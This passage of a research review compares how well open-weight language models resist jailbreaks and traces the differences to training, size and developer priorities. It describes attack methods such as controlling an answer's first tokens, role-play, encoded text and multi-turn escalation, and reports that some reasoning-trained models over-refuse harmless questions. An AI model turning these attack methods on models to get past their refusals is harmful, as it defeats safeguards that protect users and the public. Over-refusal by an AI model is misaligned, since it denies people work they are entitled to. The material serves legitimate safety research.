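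Cisco's percentages suggest that it ran several hundred conversations with each model. Role-play attacks succeeded against Gemma 19.80% of the time, and no fraction with a denominator below 101 rounds to that figure. But the overall attack success rate against Gemma, 25.86%, doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 62, 480 or 499, so Cisco may have excluded some conversations or calculated the rates in another way. Cisco could clear this up by publishing the counts.

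Chang and colleagues propose increasing the single-turn test to at least 4,096 prompts per model and sending each prompt three to five times. Quadrupling the number of prompts would halve the margins of error. Even then, the 1.1-point gap between GLM-4.5-Air and the two leading models would be about as large as its margin of error, so the order of the top three might still be unknown.

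## Training choices that change how a model refuses

Some differences between models are too large to be chance and persist when testers change the prompts, the settings or the judge. Training probably explains most of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and many developers also use reinforcement learning. Each stage can strengthen or weaken refusals, and so can later training by a company that adapts the model to its own work.

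Without the training data, outsiders mostly compare finished models that share part of their training history. A few fully open projects allow stronger tests because researchers can repeat the training with one component left out.

### Thirty-two models under the same attacks

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used about 22,000 prompts from five public datasets, two of which together include 56 jailbreak techniques, and ran them with and without further attacks. This took 4.6 million calls to the models. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, judged each response nine times, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

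The safest families were OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3. The most vulnerable were ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and Mistral's v0.3. The safest individual models were gpt-oss-20b, the thinking version of Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b, in that order.

Age explains some of these gaps. Mistral's Ministral 3, from December 2025, resisted attacks far better than its older v0.3 model. But Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's openPangu, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which was more than a year old.

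A model that does well on average can still have a serious weakness. Gemma 3 27B ranked among the five safest models, yet one role-play jailbreak worked on it every time. Jailbreaks that use encoded text raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-Next's thinking version 4.4-fold. The ranking relies on a judge from Alibaba, whose own models are in the ranking, and on each model's worst result across several attacks.

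Model families differ in data, methods and architecture, so the ranking can't show which difference made gpt-oss safer than Seed-OSS. The top three models all use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each token. Li and colleagues do not attribute the result to this design, because the developers' safety training isn't comparable. Their more informative comparisons change one thing at a time, starting with where the attack text appears.

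### Why the first words of an answer matter

Controlling how a model's answer begins raised attack success rates 3.4-fold on average for models answering without extended reasoning, and the attack worked on Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct 96.5% of the time. Putting the same wording in the user's message had little effect. The models had evidently learned to judge users' requests, but not to stop once they had begun a harmful answer.

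Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had already described the cause as shallow safety alignment. They meant that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a whole harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

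Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 80% of the time and completes it 90% of the time after starting, so it produces the full answer 72% of the time. If safety training reduces the first probability to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the rate falls to 0.9% and the model looks very safe. But if anything gets the model past the opening, it still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time.

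Qi and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained models began over 96% of their answers with the same one or two stock refusal phrases. Making the base models begin with such a phrase was almost enough to make them look safe. For Llama 2, it cut the base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%.

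They also measured how far safety training had changed the model at each position in a harmful answer. For position k they calculated

D(k) = KL[π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎)]

x is the request, y₍<k₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and π is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the two models behaved much alike deep into a harmful answer.

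Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse beyond the opening words of its answer. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that language models generate text consistent with what came before, which favours continuing a harmful answer once it has begun.

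Further training can make a model's refusals harder to bypass. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. When an attacker supplied a short harmful opening to the answer, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Deliberately retraining the model to be harmful could still break its refusals.

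Shallow alignment remains common. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as a known feature of current models and trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer, so that safety depends less on the opening words. Some closed models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues raised the attack success rate on one dataset from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate stayed at 0.2% for GPT-5.2. Training may not account for all of this variation, because the services also give customers different amounts of control over an answer's opening.

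### How reasoning can help

A model that reasons before answering has more chances to recover from a bad start. Developers can use this by training the model to consult a written safety policy as it reasons. Guan and colleagues proposed this method, called deliberative alignment, in 2024. Latif and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning improves safety when models are trained to reason about safety rules.

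The gpt-oss models appear to reason in this way. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker made gpt-oss-20b begin its reasoning as though it would help write a fake review. The model then considered OpenAI's policy, classed the request as disallowed, and refused. In a similar test, Qwen3-14B's reasoning went through the stages of making a bomb, though its final answer was a refusal.

Attacks that controlled the opening succeeded less often when models reasoned. On one dataset, the strongest version succeeded 0% of the time against gpt-oss-120b with full reasoning and 35.2% of the time in its fast mode. Across all the models, the success rate was 5.8 percentage points lower with reasoning than without.

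### How reasoning can hurt

When the opening was not attacked, reasoning often made models less safe. Li and colleagues tested four models with thinking on and off on SORRY-Bench, a dataset that includes some jailbreaks. The table gives the share of responses the judge marked unsafe.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, reasoning or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
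| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

The average rises by 7 points if harmful reasoning counts as a failure, but by 1.5 points if the tester scores the answers alone, so most of the apparent harm is in the reasoning. The judge sometimes flagged reasoning that merely discussed a harmful request before refusing it. GLM-4.5-Air was safer with thinking on under either scoring rule.

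Separate instruct and thinking versions of the same base model show a similar pattern. The thinking versions of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B were more vulnerable than the instruct versions when nobody interfered with the opening, but less vulnerable when somebody did. This helps explain why the thinking version of Qwen3-Next ranked second overall, since the ranking uses each model's worst result. In the Ministral 3 family, however, the instruct version was safer throughout. Because each version had its own post-training, comparing these pairs can't isolate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the data used to teach it.

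Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, looked at three ways of turning an instruct model into a reasoning model: fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They scored only the final answers.

| Result with ordinary prompts | Instruct | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
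|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Answers with stereotypes | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

All three kinds of reasoning model refused more harmless questions, so they had not simply become more compliant. The fine-tuned models also refused about three quarters of ordinary questions about the news and answered almost none correctly, which suggests the training had damaged them generally. Some results did improve. For example, when attackers used examples to encourage leaks of personal data, the distilled models had a leak rate of 49.7%, compared with 96.5% for the instruct models. Kini and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and used a different set for each method, so comparing the columns is not a reliable way to rank the methods.

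*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares one such pair more directly. On reasoning tests, s1.1-7B, a reasoning model related to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 57.8, while the instruct model averaged 40.2. On safety, s1.1-7B averaged 38.3 and the instruct model averaged 82.8.

The lost refusals may be easy to recover. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) argues that reasoning training masks safety behaviour rather than erasing it, and reports restoring much of that behaviour in four reasoning models with light retraining. Latif and colleagues reduced the unsafe rate of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9% using only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless. Its score on a maths test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. They trained the model only once, and the same Claude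 model scored both the training and the final test, so the gain needs independent confirmation.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that safety training with reinforcement learning gave better safety results than supervised fine-tuning on two reasoning models and preserved their reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on one safety dataset lowered a score on hard science questions from 49.2 to 47.5, while the score after reinforcement learning was 49.7.

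### What a model inherits through distillation

DeepSeek made small reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. Li and colleagues compared five of these with the models they list as the starting points. The largest change they report was for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With an attack added to the user's message, the success rate on one dataset was 7.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 58.6% for the distilled model. (DeepSeek says that it started from the later Llama 3.3, so the match is not exact.)

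The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that simple distillation systematically weakens safety. Two of the distilled models, based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, resisted attacks in the user's message better than the models they started from. Some of the others were originally base models without instruction training, which rarely refused in the first place. The conclusion is most convincing for models that already refused well and whose new training data did little to preserve that.

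Imitating a safer model doesn't guarantee safety. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B the same kind of safety fine-tuning with examples from two sources. Attacks succeeded 11.4% of the time when the model had generated its own examples and 26.2% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them, though Claude's examples raised the model's utility score from 63.7% to 69.0%. *Mitigating Safety Tax* likewise found that adapting safety examples to the model being trained helps. On one test, this reduced harmful answers to 4.8%, compared with 17.1% for the original examples.

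### Evidence from fully open models

When a project publishes its training data, researchers can run a more direct test called an ablation, in which they retrain the model without one component. Ai2 did this for *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of open post-training methods and data. Removing the safety examples from supervised fine-tuning changed the average safety score but left most other skills roughly the same. Safety examples therefore seem to add refusals to an ordinary chat model without greatly reducing its other abilities, although the reasoning models above sometimes lost ability.

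The choice of training examples also matters. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of plain and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. WildJailbreak gave the best safety results of the safety datasets compared on an earlier Tulu model.

Training examples that have nothing to do with safety can weaken refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traced the loss of safety to individual examples in the Tulu data. Removing them lowered the success rate of GCG attacks on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 47.7% to 37.0%, without reducing general ability. The rate was 52.0% when random examples were removed and 47.3% when the examples that a judge model rated unsafe were removed. The latter result suggests that many of the damaging examples do not look harmful.

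*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a later family of Ai2 models, with an Instruct version for quick answers and a Think version that reasons. About 4% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Think model concern safety, and DeepSeek R1 generated their answers. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter models after each stage of training. The table combines their results with Ai2's safety score, where higher is safer.

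| Stage | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Ai2 safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | Not given |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% | 65.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 70.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. The later stages made Instruct slightly less safe on all three measures, while the results for Think were mixed. Instruct was always safer than Think, but the two had different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

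Ai2 added the safety examples to a small set of reasoning examples, but it reported only the effect on general ability, which improved slightly, and not the effect on safety. OpenThinker3, a model from the project that supplied much of Olmo's maths and science data, scored only 31.6 for safety. Olmo 3 Think's higher score is consistent with a benefit from safety examples, though the two models also differ in other ways.

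In the Olmo models, the effect of reinforcement learning on safety also depends on the training task. Ai2 released several experimental models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on different tasks. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 39.0% for the base model, compared with 55.7% after training on general chat, 35.1% after maths and 10.3% after instruction following.

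*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss Apertus project, gives a rare account of what can go wrong. It reports that an existing safety dataset contained refusals of harmless requests and some harmful answers to dangerous ones, so the team had one model rewrite the answers and another check them. Safety examples made up about 0.4% of the text examples for supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test, the team repeated some instruction data five times near the end of pretraining. Benchmark scores improved but safety got worse, apparently because the model had overfitted to a small number of refusals.

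Open projects can also publish the rules they train their models to follow. *Apertus* (2025), which describes the first version of the model, includes a charter of principles based on Switzerland's constitutional values. Version 1.5 has a final training stage devoted to this charter.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining and non-safety post-training data. OpenAI trained one to refuse harmful requests and the other to give as helpful an answer as it safely could. A tester who counts only refusals could rate the second version as less safe even if its answers contained nothing dangerous.

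### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals much more in one model than in another. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on three ordinary tasks and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Training task | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2, opening words protected | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | Not applicable | 1.8% |
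| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The two models looked equally safe before this training. Afterwards, Gemma would have been a much safer choice for a company that wanted to summarise conversations, but the company could not have learned this by testing the released models.

The middle column shows the effect of a training method that penalises large changes to the first five tokens of an answer. The method prevented most of the loss, which supports the idea that refusals depend on those tokens. The protected Llama model learned the first two tasks almost as well as with ordinary training, but its maths accuracy reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

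Some harmless fine-tuning data weakens a model's safety more than other harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken it the most. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning speech-processing models on carefully selected harmless recordings raised jailbreak success rates from single digits to as high as 87%.

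Models that refuse less often after fine-tuning may still recognise harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. Even when refusals had declined, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activity. The fine-tuning had apparently weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing, which may be why a small amount of retraining can restore refusals.

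Pretraining choices also affect how well refusals withstand attacks after fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) fine-tuned several models on school maths and then attacked them. Attacks succeeded more often on a model pretrained on only the safest text than on one pretrained on all the text, but adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text reduced the success rate from 38.8% to 33.6%.

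## Developer priorities, size and capability as explanations

Training choices explain many differences between models, but not why one developer trains its models to refuse more reliably than another. Researchers have pointed to developers' priorities, the size and capability of their models, their customers and the law. They mostly proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and several often fit the same results.

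### What Cisco inferred from model cards

Chang and colleagues concluded from their eight-model study that developers' priorities affect how well models resist manipulation. They describe Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 as capability-focused and Gemma 3 as safety-oriented.

Their evidence comes from the developers' own documents. Meta writes that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Mistral acknowledges that Large-2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Google, by contrast, mentions "rigorous safety protocols" and a low risk of misuse. Chang and colleagues add that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning, and Zhipu reported results from safety tests.

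These passages show what developers wrote, but are only indirect evidence of how they trained their models. The argument is also partly circular, because Chang and colleagues treat their own test results as a sign of which companies invested in safety over long conversations. They also suggest that Qwen's training for helpfulness lets attackers succeed by presenting requests as research or fiction. But role-play, the strategy closest to fiction, succeeded against Qwen3-32B 84% of the time, less often than gradual escalation (89%) or splitting up the request (87%).

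The models also differ in age and size. The table counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which are a fraction of the total in mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Developer's report discusses safety | Multi-turn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | March 2025 | 1 billion | Yes | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 3.6 billion | Yes | 39.66% |
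| GLM-4.5-Air | July 2025 | 12 billion | Yes | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | Yes | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | August 2025 | 37 billion | No | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 33 billion | No | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | 70 billion | Yes | 87.02% |
| Mistral Large-2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | No | 92.78% |

The three developers that did not discuss safety are all in the bottom half, which fits Cisco's explanation. The rank correlation between not discussing safety and the attack success rate is 0.62. But the attack success rate's correlation with parameters used per token is 0.98, so someone could use the same results to argue that small models are safer. The 0.98 is probably partly luck, since the correlation falls to 0.62 when total parameters are used instead. Older models also tended to do worse, with a correlation of 0.52. Gemma is small,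 fairly recent and from a company that stresses safety, while Mistral Large-2 is large, old and from one that does not. Eight models, each from a different developer, are too few to separate these causes.

### Size within a model family

Models in one family usually share a developer and much of their training, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of size. Li and colleagues found no general relationship between size and safety across their 32 open models. Within families, larger Gemma models were safer, while larger gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek models were less safe. The Gemma and gpt-oss trends each come from only two sizes.

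Petrova and Burden, by contrast, found that larger Qwen3 models scored higher, with 3.31 out of 5 at 14 billion parameters, 3.32 at 32 billion and 3.77 at 235 billion. Their Mistral scores show no steady trend, at 3.05 for Small, 3.16 for Medium and 2.92 for Large. Differences between the tests may explain why the two studies got different results for Qwen. Li and colleagues ranked models by their worst results, which usually came from attacks that wrote the start of the model's answer, while most of Petrova and Burden's scenarios relied on pressure from a user. A larger model may be better at resisting that pressure without being any better at stopping once it has begun a harmful answer.

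Mid-sized models can also be more vulnerable than smaller and larger ones in the same family. *JailBound* (2026) found this pattern for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The pattern could reconcile two results for Gemma, since the one-billion-parameter model did well in Cisco's tests and Li and colleagues found the 27-billion-parameter model safer than the 12-billion one. However, *JailBound* also found the smallest Gemma vulnerable across an unusually broad range of risks.

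*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that size did not significantly predict robustness across seven models, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. The correlation was fairly strong at −0.64, though with only seven models it would have to be beyond about ±0.79 to be significant. The choice of judge also changed which model looked most vulnerable, from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral 7B.

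Whether size helps probably depends on training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not reliably more robust without safety training. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks to help it resist them, worked better on larger models. The type of attack also matters. In the Qwen2.5 tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, size gave much more protection against a computationally heavy attack than against ready-made templates.

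### How much capability explains

Size is only a rough guide to capability, since newer models can do more with fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, measures of capability account for about 10% to 83% of the variation in safety scores (R²), depending on the estimate.

One of the two lowest figures comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gave an R² of 0.097 between resistance to attack and scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The data came from a spring 2025 contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. Researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4o and the much larger and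 more capable GPT-4.5 were closer in robustness than their capabilities suggested.

Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same result in a newer contest, which AISI also helped to run. Across 13 models, the correlation between GPQA scores and attack success was −0.31 (R² = 0.096). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, however, the more capable models were more robust.

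With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could explain anywhere from none of the variation to about half of it.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a much stronger relationship, with more capable targets being harder to break. They removed refusals from 22 models and used them to attack 29 targets. For each target, they took the highest success rate any attacker reached on 50 harmful requests. A curve based on scores from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro explained 83% of the variation in these rates.

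Their explanation is that success depends on the gap between attacker and target:

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

An attacker that scores 62% has a gap of 0.49 against a target that scores 50%, and −0.90 against one that scores 80%. Attack success rates fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

| Study | What the safety score measures | Number of models | Variation explained by capability |
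|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Resistance to replayed attacks on agents | Up to 19 | 10% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Resistance to planted instructions | 13 | 10% |
| Petrova and Burden | Behaviour under pressure | 19 | 52% |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Resistance to jailbreaks written by models | 25 | 83% |

The type of attacker may explain much of this range. Panfilov and colleagues used attackers of limited ability, which a capable target could outclass. The contests involved hundreds or thousands of people, who could keep trying and reuse methods that had worked elsewhere. Planted instructions may also work better on capable models because those models follow instructions more readily. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, these attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

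The 83% figure also excludes four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect this was due to excessive refusals in Llama 2 and adversarial training in Llama 3 8B. Later Llama models fit the general trend. These exceptions suggest that heavy safety training can outweigh capability, and that robustness can vary greatly between one developer's releases.

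### AISI's evidence on developers' effort

AISI attributes robustness mainly to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences. It measures robustness by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes with one leading system and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A publicly known attack was enough for the first system, while the second required a new one.

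*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the same work, gives two more comparisons. In the first, recent models from different companies took about 30 minutes and five hours to break. In the second, a single model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's size and general capability were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. The company had protected against biological misuse more heavily than against other harmful requests.

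FAR.AI's summary of the talk says that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. If the comparison is with the five-hour model, breaking an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes. Davies doesn't give this figure in the talk itself, and AISI's report says that attacks on open-weight models took about as long as attacks on less well-defended closed ones. The ratio reflects differences in guardrails as well as training.

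AISI does not appear to have updated the ratio. Some of its later work on open-weight models measures capability instead. In summer 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI has better grounds than most outsiders for attributing robustness to developers' effort, because it works with several developers and knows about some of their defences. But its report gives no budgets or staff numbers, and Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough" measure. Attack time also depends on the attackers' skill, which improves over time.

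### Money, customers, deployers and national rules

**Spending on safety.** Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between families reflect different investments in safety research, and Petrova and Burden give greater investment as a likely reason for closed models' lead. Both infer the spending from the results. Panfilov and colleagues wanted to use the computing power devoted to safety training as a measure, but developers rarely disclose it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady work on layered defences. However, it compares only closed models, so it offers little guidance on how much an open-weight developer should spend on training. The direct evidence, from experiments with fully open models, is that particular changes in training affect refusals. More money may pay for such changes, but nobody has published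 what they cost.

**Customers who want fewer refusals.** Petrova and Burden suggest that open-weight developers may face pressure to make their models less restrictive to suit more uses. This is plausible and would fit Meta's move from Llama 2, which sometimes refused harmless requests, to later models that were easier to attack. But a change in training methods would explain that move just as well. Better evidence would be internal documents, or a developer's announcement that it had reduced refusals because of complaints, followed by tests of its models before and after the change.

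Meta relies on deployers to supply guardrails and says in its documents that it expects developers to tailor safety to their own uses. This is direct evidence of its policy, but it doesn't establish that Meta trained Llama less thoroughly as a result. OpenAI also leaves much of the protection to deployers, yet gpt-oss did well in most comparisons, so relying on deployers doesn't have to mean weak refusals.

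China's 2023 rules on generative AI services prohibit some political content, which gives Chinese developers a reason to train their models to refuse particular requests. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work that found DeepSeek's models better aligned on region-specific questions. That finding covers only certain subjects, and a model that avoids a political topic may still help with fraud. National rules also can't explain the large differences between Chinese developers, such as the gap between Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and ByteDance's Seed-OSS in Li and colleagues' ranking.

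### A design that could separate the causes

An experiment could vary size and safety training independently. Suppose a researcher takes a small and a large base model from one family and makes two versions of each, one with light safety training and one with heavy. The attack success rates below are invented.

| Size | Light safety training | Heavy safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 60% | 25% |
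| 70 billion parameters | 55% | 10% |

The larger model is safer with either kind of training, and heavy training helps it more. But if one developer had released only the small model with heavy training and another only the large model with light training, the published rates would be 25% for the small model and 55% for the large one, and readers might conclude that larger models are less safe. Cisco's comparison of Gemma with Mistral Large-2 has the same weakness.

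Chang and colleagues recommend comparing sizes within a family, such as gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b. Such pairs are easy to obtain, but they only partly isolate the effect of size because a developer may train the two models differently. The best way to isolate it would be to give all the models the same safety training, which Panfilov and colleagues considered for their target models but rejected as too expensive and unlike real releases.

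Each version also needs several training runs, because chance affects the outcome. Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave the same safety training to 150 models of one billion parameters each. The models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each set. The model from each run was post-trained twice, separately, with the examples in a different order. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often jailbreaks worked, differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the interval for the choice of data is 12% to 70%), and larger models may behave differently.

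The researcher should also use many kinds of attack. In the same study, two models trained on the same data in separate runs had the same most effective jailbreak template, out of 91, only 27% of the time. A researcher who used only one template could easily mistake a chance difference between training runs for a difference in developers' priorities.

Repeating the pretraining of a very large model would cost too much for most researchers, so they also need evidence from ordinary releases. They could collect several models from each developer, test them under the same conditions and fit

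logit(attack success rate) = a + b₁ × capability + b₂ × log(size) + b₃ × release date + developer effect + release effect

The developer effect is what a company's models have in common after allowing for capability, size and date, and the release effect is how one model differs from the company's others. The two can't be separated when a study tests only one model per developer, as Cisco's did. Testing several releases from each developer might show that a company's models are consistently robust, or that they vary as much as Meta's have.

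The comparison should include models of similar capability from different developers, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. Otherwise the result depends on extrapolating how a weaker developer's models would behave if they were as capable as a stronger developer's. Even a consistent difference between developers wouldn't show whether spending, customers or regulation caused it. To identify the cause, developers would need to disclose what they changed between releases, such as the amount of safety data, and ideally publish a version trained without the change.
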